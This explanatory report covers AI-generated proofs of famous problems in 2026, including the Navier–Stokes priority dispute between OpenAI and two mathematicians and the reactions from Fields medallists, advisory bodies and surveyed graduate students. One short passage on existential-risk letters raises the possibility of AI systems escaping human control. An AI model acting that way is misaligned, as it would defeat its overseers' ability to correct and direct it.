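OpenAI and its rivals started from the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Madrid. Most other researchers simulated a likely blow-up on a computer and then proved that the numerical errors could not matter. Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that does not need a computer in his 2021 doctoral thesis, which Córdoba supervised. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the two combine infinitely many "layers", each a well-behaved solution, into a flow that blows up. Every layer has a smooth force, but the combined force may not be smooth. By 2023 they had constructed a blow-up with a rough force for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction (ν = 0).

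Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the Jacobian counterexample, set out to make the force smooth. They worked on it for about a year with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Buckmaster describes this as a personal collaboration that involved neither employer. He credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas and wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that it "would have been nice to do this ourselves".

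OpenAI's paper also cites their work, as the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) pointed out. Attribution therefore worked better here than in the unit distance case, at least for published ideas, but the dispute was about unpublished ones.

### From August to 9 September

The two sides agree on most of the sequence.

| Date | Event | Whose account |
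|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force | Buckmaster |
| 22 August | They confirm the proof in Lean and begin turning it into something readable | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that two Millennium problems have fallen, and sets the model to work on all the open ones | OpenAI |
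| 3 September | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI about a rumour that Anthropic has solved a major problem, and gets a reply the same day | Buckmaster |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents find the Navier–Stokes proof | OpenAI |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes the Lean check and approaches the pair. Buckmaster talks to Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI | Both |
| 7 September | Just before midnight, Buckmaster posts a statement about the dispute and announces the pair's results | Buckmaster |
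| 8 September | About 12 hours later, OpenAI publishes its proof. Bubeck answers Buckmaster on X | OpenAI and Bubeck |
| 9 September | OpenAI issues a stronger denial that it benefited from Buckmaster's data | OpenAI |

OpenAI began training the model on 28 August and began work on the Millennium problems on 1 September. The second date is consistent with the proof's arrival on 5 September after 88 hours, which means work on it must have started between the morning of 1 September and the morning of 2 September. OpenAI's agents had therefore been running for at least a day when Buckmaster sent his email, so the email cannot have prompted the work.

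OpenAI says a rumour prompted its attempt. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem and was "curious if ours could do it too". One post on X predicting such a result drew 3.4 million views over a weekend. Every specific in it was wrong, according to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week*, a collection of posts about the affair. Buckmaster and Alpöge had the Euler result, two related ones, and an unchecked proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction, but they had not solved Navier–Stokes itself.

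### Where the accounts conflict

Buckmaster suspected that more than a rumour had reached OpenAI. In Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, he is quoted as calling the proof's use of a force "a bright red flag", because almost nobody else he knew of was working on that route. OpenAI answers that it gave all four official statements to separate groups of agents, and two of the four allow a force. The agents could also have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers in their copy of the internet. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck says that the company solved the Euler problem by totally different means from the pair's. The magazine adds that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs. That similarity alone is not evidence of a leak, because published work is enough to explain it.

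OpenAI's announcement partly supports Buckmaster on how much humans helped. Bubeck's first message to Alpöge said the model had proved the result "with very little human input". Buckmaster writes that this turned out to be untrue, and that a whole team had worked on the problem. OpenAI says its staff first tried easier problems, and that nearly 100 agents produced a blow-up for the Euler equations without any force in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas from group to group. Bubeck says nobody on the team knew enough about fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics. If so, the proof is still AI-generated, but the staff managed the search for it and did much more than write a single prompt.

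The most bitter disagreement concerns the conversations of 6 September. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI made two offers. In the first, the pair would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post the Navier–Stokes result the next day. In the second, Buckmaster alone would write a paper presenting the Navier–Stokes result and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had found it. Buckmaster refused both offers. He also alleges that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author.

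TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports Bubeck's side. He says he "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge from his own work. He admits saying that things would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic, but says he was talking about a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, with Buckmaster as lead author. This could well be the second offer Buckmaster describes. If so, they disagree more about whether OpenAI's proposal was fair than about what it was. Bubeck also alleges that Buckmaster and Alpöge had admitted using internal Anthropic models for their Euler proof, and says he therefore could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic. If that is true, they, like OpenAI, had tools that other mathematicians lacked.

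Buckmaster said he would go public if OpenAI released its result as proposed. He alleges that the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?", which he took as a threat. Bubeck does not deny making a remark about careers. He says he was responding to a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press, withdrew the remark immediately, and deeply regrets the wording. Altman wrote that Bubeck and his colleagues had acted "with integrity and generosity". TNW noted that no independent process had tested either account, and no public finding had settled the matter by early December.

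### Drafts in Codex

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on them and got no answer to that question. He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data and was "not accusing anyone of anything".

On 8 September OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work before its release, but said it could not rule out, "while unlikely", that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. The next evening it told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the last two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes both statements. The second statement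 covers the August breakthrough, which could otherwise have been a concern because it came before training began on 28 August. It does not cover the project's earlier months, and it mentions only Buckmaster's prompts.

No evidence has emerged that OpenAI used the drafts, but outsiders can't check the denial. TNW lists information that would help: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI's terms allowed training on that data, and the agents' logs.

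For other researchers, the terms of service matter more than this one case. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI may train on what people type into personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless they opt out, but excludes business products by default. A graduate student who pays for a subscription is more likely to have a personal account than a professor whose university has a contract. Opting out is quick, but many users may not know that they need to. Users also struggle to judge the risk. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) complains that companies never explain what it means to use someone's data "to improve model performance". He now wonders whether a person who partly solves a Millennium problem with ChatGPT might be helping someone else to finish first.

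### Priority when a rumour can start a computation

OpenAI recognised the pair's priority for the Euler equations with a smooth force and claimed priority for itself for Navier–Stokes. That is correct by the usual rule. The rule worked fairly well when a rumour of a proof was little help to rivals, who still needed months or years to find their own. Now a company can start work within a day of hearing a rumour and have a proof within a week.

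News that somebody has solved a problem is a hint to everyone else, because it shows that the problem is within reach. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour of a bug can be enough for someone to set AI agents looking for it. Terence Tao likewise wrote, in a post that Live Science quotes, that even a rumour could now trigger a huge AI effort to "flatten" a mathematical problem before the original project had time to reach its full potential.

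Few organisations can afford to do this. Bubeck put the computing cost of the Navier–Stokes proof at several million dollars, and OpenAI told reporters that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort. The European Mathematical Society celebrated the result but called outsiders' lack of access to the model "a major problem" for open science. For now, then, a postdoc with a good idea has more to fear from a company than from a rival postdoc who hears about it. The risk is mainly to work on problems famous enough that solving them is good publicity, though cheaper models would widen it.

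The case also shows that anyone who takes time to make a proof readable before publishing it now runs a bigger risk of losing priority. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a Lean-checked result on 22 August but did not want to publish it as it stood, since Buckmaster thought the first version was the most horrendous proof he had ever read. They spent the next sixteen days trying to understand and rewrite it, which was very close to the proof digestion that Tao had called for in Philadelphia. This had begun to work, and Gamburd reports that Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call. After the rumours, the pair released everything in a hurry, and Buckmaster apologised that the Euler paper could "only be described as AI slop".

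Researchers could respond by telling the AI labs what they are working on. The OpenAI mathematician who answered Buckmaster's email on 3 September asked for details so that they could avoid competing, and offered computing time. But nothing obliged OpenAI to avoid a problem after learning that someone else was working on it. Journals expect referees, who also see unpublished work, to keep it confidential and not to exploit it, but mathematicians had no such understanding with AI companies.

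Mathematicians could also tell everyone less about their work. Tao warned that the incentives might now favour hiding promising research directions, which would "reverse centuries of traditions of open science". Gamburd recalls that mathematicians guarded their methods before the Enlightenment, and that Niccolò Tartaglia revealed his solution of the cubic equation only under an oath of secrecy. Secrecy would be hardest on people without permanent posts. Unlike a tenured professor, who can keep quiet for two years, a postdoc has to give talks and explain unfinished work to the people who will write recommendation letters.

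The Navier–Stokes paper names only "OpenAI" on its title page, as the unit distance paper did. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), a note signed by "a worried Belgian researcher", objects that readers can't tell from this who contributed the strategy, what the company's researchers did and what the agents did. OpenAI's announcement gives some of this information, but a committee or a historian would normally look at the paper.

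### The days afterwards

Buckmaster's statement called the result "a Deep Blue-Kasparov moment", after the 1997 match in which a computer beat the world chess champion, because a mathematician with a language model could now do so much in a month. He thought this should change how the profession trains students, gives credit and referees papers, and asked for an unhurried discussion. Hours later Buckmaster (2026) posted again to say there was "a far bigger story here" than his dispute.

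Reactions to the mathematics were mixed. Fefferman was thrilled, and Córdoba told Scientific American that he and Martínez-Zoroa were "a little bit in shock". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that he no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem. He called human mathematicians "forevermore dethroned" as the planet's main provers of theorems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes him and describes some optimism online, but also much grief, confusion and fear. Within the week, 25 Fields medallists published a joint letter.

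The magazine's mathematics editor, Jordana Cepelewicz, attended a talk on 10 September at the University of California, Berkeley, by Ken Ono, a well-known number theorist who had left academia for the AI startup Axiom Math. Ono told the audience of about 150 students, postdocs and professors "You need to brace", and said they might be graduating into "a profession that might not even exist", or into one very different from what they had expected.

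The audience was angry. People whispered, exchanged glances and interrupted every slide with questions. One person was unsure what to take away from the talk. That is understandable, because Ono's warning to brace for change did not tell a fourth-year student whether to change thesis topic, learn to use the tools or leave. Ono's new employer also stood to gain from the change he was predicting, and he had moved there only after a full academic career.

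## The Fields medallists' letter and its critics, September 2026

The medallists published their letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, on 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Its 25 authors ranged from Pierre Deligne, who won the Fields Medal in 1978, to Yu Deng, who won it seven weeks before the letter. Tao (2026), one of the 25, wrote on his blog that the letter came out of a week of discussions among them. They thought the matter too urgent for the wide consultation that had preceded the Leiden Declaration.

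Some of the medallists had sounded calmer earlier in the year. Martin Hairer thought in February that mathematics was safe, and Tao praised OpenAI's products in a company video in the spring. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (2026) that Tao now had mixed feelings about "that infamous advertisement". He thought AI companies were racing to build powerful autonomous systems regardless of their value to society.

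### What the medallists wrote

Their central claim is that AI companies harm mathematics by using its open problems as a benchmark, a test of a model's ability. Famous problems have served as landmarks because solving one usually brought new ideas that others could develop and teach, as Tao had also said in Philadelphia. The medallists therefore call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A company that wants only the solution can skip developing and teaching the ideas behind it, and the medallists fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster "could destroy fertile ground".

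The medallists also argue that supervisors choose problems for students mainly to develop their skills, and that this takes time and conversation. They say companies rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new methods or cited the earlier work, which raises questions of plagiarism. In their view, AI-generated ideas also need mathematicians willing to develop them and pass them on. They see the same threat to other intellectual work, because years of training have always produced skilled people as well as finished products.

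They offer no cases or figures. First Proof and the unit distance paper give good support to the complaint about citations, although OpenAI did cite the main human work behind its Navier–Stokes proof. The claim about fertile ground is harder to assess because AI systems had been solving major problems for only four months. Thurston's experience with foliations supports it, since a rapid run of theorems led mathematicians to leave that field. Kun and Thom's experience counts against it, because they quickly simplified and extended OpenAI's result on non-sofic groups.

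The medallists ask mathematicians, companies and society to address these issues urgently, but they don't propose specific remedies. They don't ask companies to stop, slow down, share their models or pay for anything. They write that the profession must adapt "in several ways" without naming any, and they don't mention hiring. Their letter makes one main accusation, whereas the eleven-page Leiden Declaration makes separate requests of individuals, institutions, governments and companies.

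This probably made the letter easier to sign, since people who wanted to ban AI-generated proofs could agree with it, as could people who wanted free access to the models that produce them. The letter had more than 7,200 signatures after five days and nearly 8,000 by 22 September. The Leiden Declaration had 4,443 after five months.

### Gowers and Nguyen on understanding

Timothy Gowers, who also holds a Fields Medal, published a post on 17 September titled *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026). It begins with a story that supports the signatories. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says among other things that two positive whole-number cubes never add up to a third. He began by checking whether the difference between consecutive cubes could be a cube. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24,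 which go up by 6 each time. Trying higher powers, he found that repeated differences of nth powers always reach the constant n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

This did not prove Fermat's theorem, but it helped Gowers understand difference sequences much better when his teachers later reached them. He warns that he has partly reconstructed the story from memories half a century old. He tells it to show that people learn from working on a problem even if they fail to solve it, a point the medallists had stressed.

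He could not accept their ranking of goals. *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, an essay he had written a quarter of a century earlier, describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand a subject to those who value understanding because it helps them solve problems. He thought mathematics had benefited from having both, and he didn't want to tell a large share of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. He says his own attitude is very close to that of Jacob Tsimerman, who didn't sign either.

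The objection is a fair criticism of the sentence about tools and proxies, but most of the letter doesn't depend on that sentence. Missing citations and untrained students are bad for mathematicians whether they care more about solving problems or about understanding. If anything, the problem-solvers have more to lose when a machine solves a problem before they do, because people who want to understand the theorem can still learn from a well-explained machine proof. Gowers himself suspected that most signatories worried less about individual understanding than about the community's shared understanding.

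He agreed that mathematics was in crisis and feared that mathematicians would become "bitterly divided" over it. Since critics might call him pro-AI, he listed his ties to OpenAI. The company gives him free use of its Pro models and sometimes early access, usually a few days ahead, but has never paid him. He has also lost out from the success of language models, which now prove theorems without any of the insights of his research group in Cambridge. The group was trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it.

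Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind, disagreed with the medallists more thoroughly in a reply on the group blog Proofs and Prompts, published in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that ideas of what counts as understanding, or even as a proof, have always changed. Mathematicians went from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation, and later to proofs that rely on computers. They routinely use theorems whose proofs they have never worked through. They accept the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, although its proof fills thousands of pages and no individual can fully absorb it. Nguyen sees a machine-checked AI proof as one more tool, and argues that having to interpret it may force mathematicians to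 decide what is worth understanding.

The history supports Nguyen on what mathematicians will accept more than on what satisfies them. They accepted the four-colour theorem but, as Thurston observed, still wanted a proof that a person could understand. The classification also differs from a new AI-generated proof because each part had an author who understood it, even though no one person understood the whole.

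Nguyen also recalls the long effort to determine longitude at sea. Satellite navigation has made the old skill unnecessary, and nobody regrets the convenience. But navigators needed to know where they were, while pure mathematicians seldom need the answer to a famous problem. Tao had written days earlier that mathematicians pose such problems because the effort to solve them tends to develop the field, and that a premature AI solution can "contaminate this process". Nguyen's comparison works for questions whose answers somebody needs, but not for most of the problems the medallists had in mind. His reply also doesn't address rushed announcements or missing citations.

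### Who made theorems the measure of success

The economist Joshua Gans found it odd for mathematicians to complain about benchmarks. In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), posted the day after the letter, he summarises its position as "the journey is the point". If so, he asks, why did mathematicians offer a million dollars for reaching the destination instead of using the money to pay people to work? They never restricted the prizes to humans or ruled out computers. In his view, AI engineers care about benchmarks more than almost anyone, so they predictably tried to win.

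This is a good criticism, and the letter has no answer to it. Some of Gans's supporting arguments are weaker. He reasons that people had worked on the Navier–Stokes equations for so long that they must already have had most of the benefit. But OpenAI's proof built on a method from Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 thesis, so the work was still producing new ideas. Gans also says that nobody complained before a machine won, but the Leiden Declaration did so in June and Tao did in July.

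Gans doesn't remember a similar letter in 2002, when Grigori Perelman solved another of the prize problems alone. Mathematicians offered Perelman a Fields Medal, which he turned down. But Perelman solved one famous problem and left the others for other mathematicians, while OpenAI was about to report more than 100 solutions from a single model. The medallists were complaining about this kind of speed.

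Lastly, Gans points out that people can still work on a solved problem by pretending it is open, though he concedes that few have the self-control. Students solve old problems in every mathematics course. A doctoral student can also learn this way, but normally can't earn a doctorate for solving a problem that has already been solved.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc at LMU Munich, wrote the other response on Proofs and Prompts. Doğan fully agrees with the medallists that understanding matters more than results, but is "completely dissatisfied" with what they left out. Doğan thinks nobody should have been surprised that corporations' commercial aims differ from mathematicians' aims, and that the profession looks naive when its most accomplished members announce this as a discovery, especially after Tao had spent years encouraging colleagues to engage with AI.

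That judgement is a little harsh, because OpenAI responded to the letter by contacting several mathematicians within ten days. Doğan's other criticism is harder to dismiss. Departments count papers, journals compete for results, and committees judge postdocs by their publication lists. Doğan finds it strange to build such a system and then "blame machines for becoming extraordinarily efficient" at what it rewards. In Doğan's view, twenty-five Fields medallists wasted a chance to use their standing to press universities to change.

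Gans, from outside the profession, and Doğan, from inside it, reach similar conclusions. Mathematicians made theorems the measure of success long before AI companies did, and this affects people without permanent posts most. The letter may have left this out because of haste, since Tao had already proposed giving more credit for digesting proofs. Still, it was addressed partly to mathematicians, who, unlike AI companies, can change the criteria for university jobs.

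Doğan also asks why anyone should expect AI to become extremely good at proving theorems and stop there. Gowers and Weinreich had already raised the same doubt about proof digestion.

### An enthusiast's fears

On 10 September, the day before the letter appeared, the American mathematician Matt Baker posted *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*. Baker uses AI enthusiastically but says he is angry and in mourning. He has used it to prove and formalise new theorems, write software, prepare teaching notes, proofread exams and, above all, understand mathematics that interests him. If he could keep things as they are now, he would be "thrilled". He calls AI a fantastic tool for someone at his career stage, but says students and researchers without tenure are understandably "freaking out".

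Baker thinks it is pointless to argue about whether AI is good or bad, because it isn't going away. Among the things he wants to protect are the pleasure of discovery, the community of people who share it, teaching and mentoring, and the care of knowledge built up over thousands of years. His colleague Josephine Yu wrote to him that AI was "burning the ladders for the next generation", because graduate students need time and room to struggle. She compared AI-generated mathematics to AI-generated songs, and said she wouldn't buy an album of them even if her favourite band released it.

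Baker also raises a practical problem that the medallists had not. He sits on several editorial boards, where he sees a consensus forming that journals should judge the mathematics in a paper, not how much of it AI produced. He agrees, but this leaves others to judge the author's ability. Hiring and tenure committees have long treated a prestigious journal as a sign of a paper's quality, and good publications as a sign of their author's ability. If AI can write the paper, publication in a prestigious journal may still indicate the paper's quality but no longer its author's ability.

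He expects AI to become as creative as the best mathematicians fairly soon. He also thinks the profession will probably value good teaching and exposition more than it used to, and that research ability alone will no longer be enough. He remains cautiously optimistic, partly because his notebooks hold dozens of problems that public models can't solve. He adds that Gödel's theorem guarantees there will always be problems beyond any AI. But Gödel showed that some statements can be neither proved nor disproved in any consistent system of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic and that a computer can list. People who work from the same axioms can't prove those statements either, so the theorem doesn't show that humans can solve problems that AI can't.

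Baker was also angry that companies were racing to build systems they considered extremely risky. He noted that a safety specialist had left Anthropic on the day of the Navier–Stokes announcement, warning of a more than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade.

Some mathematicians worried most about AI's danger to humanity. On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, about this danger. Green (2026) argued in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that people often dismiss such warnings as company hype, but that mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI is improving. Their experience is good evidence of that speed, but much weaker evidence about whether the systems would escape control. Tao supported the letter but was not eligible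 to sign because he had collaborated with the AI industry.

### The Association for Human Mathematics

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), which grew partly out of the response to Max Weinreich's essay, launched in the same week as the medallists' letter. Howlett reports that its organisers had started work before the Navier–Stokes news. They say in their founding announcement, *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026), that they want to protect mathematics and mathematicians "from the jaws of AI companies". Naomi Sweeting, an assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Howlett that many people had come to see the relationship with those companies as "both harmful and short-sighted".

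Membership is free and open to mathematical researchers from graduate students upwards. According to the association's *Members* page, everyone who joins makes two public commitments:

- not to work with commercial AI companies, whether by supplying technical labour, mathematical knowledge, advice or publicity;
- not to publish mathematical texts generated by AI, including referee reports and teaching materials as well as papers.

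Members can also join an AI-free caucus, whose members don't use AI models to find proofs, explore examples or pose questions.

An ordinary member may therefore use a chatbot to find a proof, provided that a person writes the paper. This makes sense if mathematicians come to understand their work by writing it up, as Weinreich and the association's statement of aims both argue. Most members go further and belong to the AI-free caucus, which included 532 of the 808 members in early October. By 21 October it included 654 of 1,008, almost the same share, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026).

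Far fewer people have joined the association than signed the medallists' letter, but it asks more of its members. A tenured professor who makes the first commitment gives up a possible consulting fee, while a graduate student gives up one of the better-paid alternatives to an academic career.

The organisers set up working groups on teaching, hiring and journal policy, subjects the medallists had not addressed. In late October, Actu Alt Plus still listed the groups' proposals as something to watch for. It also noted that membership is a public promise that does not bind any journal or university.

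### The Advisory Group

In response to the medallists' letter, OpenAI asked several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to set up an independent body instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), and invited others to join. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group. Its nine members introduced it on 21 September in *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Gowers, Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. They take no payment, publish their advice and will give it to any company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly.

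On the same day, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company wanted the group's advice on how to release the results.

The group included Hairer, who had signed the medallists' letter, and Gowers, who had refused to, but no students or postdocs. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) admits that the nine "clearly don't form a representative sample". He also expected companies to present the advice in whatever way suited them, or to ignore it. He joined because OpenAI had published its results with "abject levels of scholarship", and he felt mathematicians could hardly keep complaining if they refused to explain how to do better. He thought it would be hypocritical to sign a letter asking companies to act and then avoid talking to them,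 and that refusing would let OpenAI portray mathematicians as "out of touch luddites".

Jérôme Buzzi, a mathematician who commented on the post, doubted that the companies lacked advice, arguing that they could easily have hired academics to teach them academic standards if they had been interested. He thought mathematicians would do better to organise themselves, which is roughly what the AHM was trying to do. AHM members promise not to advise AI companies, so they could not have joined Hairer without breaking that promise.

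The group received more than 600 replies to a survey about how companies should release results. On 29 September it published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). They begin by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. The rest is advice for companies that do it anyway. The group writes that a "clear plurality" of respondents, who had chosen to take part, supported the recommendations, which is a weaker claim than a majority.

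If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated result, the group wants that person to follow the usual path of preprint, journal and talks. For a result that nobody yet understands, it asks the company to do the following:

- search the literature and cite whoever first had each idea, even if the model rediscovered it independently;
- have a model rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary paper, with a readable introduction;
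- put it in a scholarly archive that no AI company controls;
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost;
- formalise the proof as far as possible, and say clearly how much has been checked;
- explain how it chose the problems and, when it releases many results at once, how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.

The last item would answer Tao's and Wood's complaint about unreported failures.

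The group also wants companies to pay for the work of understanding their proofs, but not to direct that work. Existing nonprofits would distribute the money, with more required for important or complicated results. This proposal is more concrete than anything in the medallists' letter and could support the people who do the work, though the group leaves the choice of projects to the funders. By late October, according to Actu Alt Plus, OpenAI was financing a programme at the Simons Foundation, a large private funder of mathematics.

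Not all reactions to the advice were sceptical. Capucci (2026), a mathematician, liked that the group first invited companies not to do this work at all, and that it suggested companies would help mathematics more by giving every mathematician fair access to their best models. Such access would reduce the advantage that had let OpenAI overtake Buckmaster and Alpöge, though it would not make proofs easier to understand.

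A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI released over 700 files of mathematics at once. In a statement the next day, the AHM called this "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. It accused OpenAI of ignoring the central premise of the group's position, that companies should not test advanced problems on internal models. But the group had also asked companies that already had significant results to release them responsibly and as soon as possible. OpenAI had reported more than 100 solutions before the group gave any advice.

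On November 20 a mathematician at Anthropic announced an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, checked in Lean. AHM (2026) objected the same day that no human could reasonably claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it. The association also went beyond its call for a boycott and asked for democratic oversight of AI companies.

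## What graduate students and postdocs reported, autumn 2026

Matt Baker had written that researchers without tenure were "freaking out", but the medallists' letter didn't mention these researchers' jobs, and none of them sat on the Advisory Group. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, objected that the leading voices had been famous mathematicians, who could speculate "from the safety of a secure job". The three, all doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked graduate students and postdocs directly.

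### From an open letter at MIT to a wider survey

They began in September 2026 with a questionnaire for mathematics graduate students at MIT, and discussed the answers in an open letter to their department, posted on the department's website. They then wrote a survey for a larger audience, with more questions about how people use AI and about ethical concerns outside mathematics.

The second survey was a Google form, open from 17 September to 8 October. Colleagues at other universities sent it to their departments, often through email lists, and it also spread by word of mouth and in group chats from conferences and workshops. It received 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions. About 85% of respondents were graduate students and 15% were postdocs. Most worked in pure mathematics and most were in the United States, with others in Canada, India and four European countries.

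The survey has no response rate because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. People who were upset about AI were probably more likely to fill in a long form than people who had hardly thought about it. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey "an informal temperature check" and admit that their own opinions may have influenced the questions and the groups they contacted. They kept the list of institutions private because some respondents feared being recognised, so outsiders can't tell whether a few departments supplied most of the answers. The percentages therefore describe only these 268 people, not young mathematicians in general. The survey is better evidence that certain worries exist in many departments, and the written comments help to explain those worries.

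The form opened nine days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof and six days after the medallists published their letter. Almost everyone had answered before OpenAI released hundreds of results on 6 October, two days before the form closed. In July, a reporter for Understanding AI had spoken to more than 20 mathematicians at the Philadelphia congress, including some about to start graduate school, and was surprised that many were optimistic. Mathematicians may have become less optimistic in the two months between the congress and the form, or the congress may have attracted people who were already more optimistic.

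### Jobs and motivation

Brandenberger and colleagues published most of their results as charts and left readers to interpret them. Their text gives two of the percentages below, 69.9% and 62%. The others are readings of the charts from Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), which agree wherever both give a figure.

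| Question | Number of answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Has AI made you consider changing your plans? | 267 | 81% yes |
| Are you more or less likely to stay in academic mathematics than a couple of months ago? | 266 | 69.9% less, 9% more |
| Will AI make it harder or easier to get a tenure-track post? | 262 | 76.3% harder, 6.9% easier |
| Has AI made you more or less motivated to do research? | 263 | 77% less, 10% more |
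| How would you feel if AI solved a problem you had worked on? | 264 | 76.5% unhappy |
| If you use AI for research, do you enjoy it? | 230 | 54.8% no, 31% yes |
| How do you pay for your AI subscription? | 181 | 62% out of pocket |

The 69.9% figure, which got the most attention, is easy to misread. Respondents said only whether their chance of staying had gone up or down. A postdoc whose chance fell from 90% to 85% would give the same answer as one whose chance fell from 50% to 5%. The question also didn't mention AI. Most respondents presumably had AI in mind, since the rest of the survey was about it, but American research funding had also been unreliable since early 2025.

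Worries about funding can also change young scientists' plans. *Before the Exodus* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026), which did not ask about AI, surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedical science shortly after the US government began changing its research funding. Barely half thought they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. The two surveys measured different things, so they can't show whether funding or AI had the larger effect. But some of the mathematicians who had become less likely to stay may have been worried about grants as well as AI.

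The question about changing plans did mention AI, and 81% had considered a change because of it. Fewer than one in ten had decided to make one, and more than half of those who had considered it were still undecided. One respondent planned to ignore the problem and carry on with mathematics, but was ready to change careers later. Another was thinking of moving into AI safety.

Romero, who writes about AI, took the survey as a sign of a dying field and predicted that many of the people who would have kept the academic tradition alive will leave. But the survey recorded intentions rather than departures. Mathematics also had more candidates than posts before AI, so some people could leave without any posts going unfilled. The effect on the field would depend on who left. One respondent expected mathematics to keep attracting people even if AI solved every concrete problem, but thought they would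 be "a different crowd".

Respondents who expected a harder job market mostly blamed universities and funders rather than competition from AI. They feared that administrators would use AI to justify hiring fewer people, and one compared the price of AI tokens with a postdoc's salary. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese article about the survey, nearly 70% worried about research money moving to private AI labs. Several respondents thought nobody could predict the job market. One found it just as plausible that universities would need more mathematicians to keep up with AI.

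### Using AI without enjoying it

Most respondents used AI as an assistant. According to Radar Digital, of the 227 who listed their uses, 85% searched the literature with it, 68% looked for errors and 54% tried to prove specific results. Only 13%, about 30 people, used it to produce complete proofs. Most people who skipped this question used AI very little.

The comments suggest why so many people use a tool they don't enjoy. One respondent would "strongly prefer to never use AI in math" but worried about being left behind by people who work faster with it, and would gladly follow limits that the whole field had agreed on. A doctoral student who refused to use AI, wanting to learn to solve problems, saw that students who used it had more publications. The student also doubted that people were honest about how much they used it. A third respondent had tried AI and found it useless, but feared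 that readers would now assume everyone was using it. Someone who avoids AI could then fall behind in publications without getting credit for working alone.

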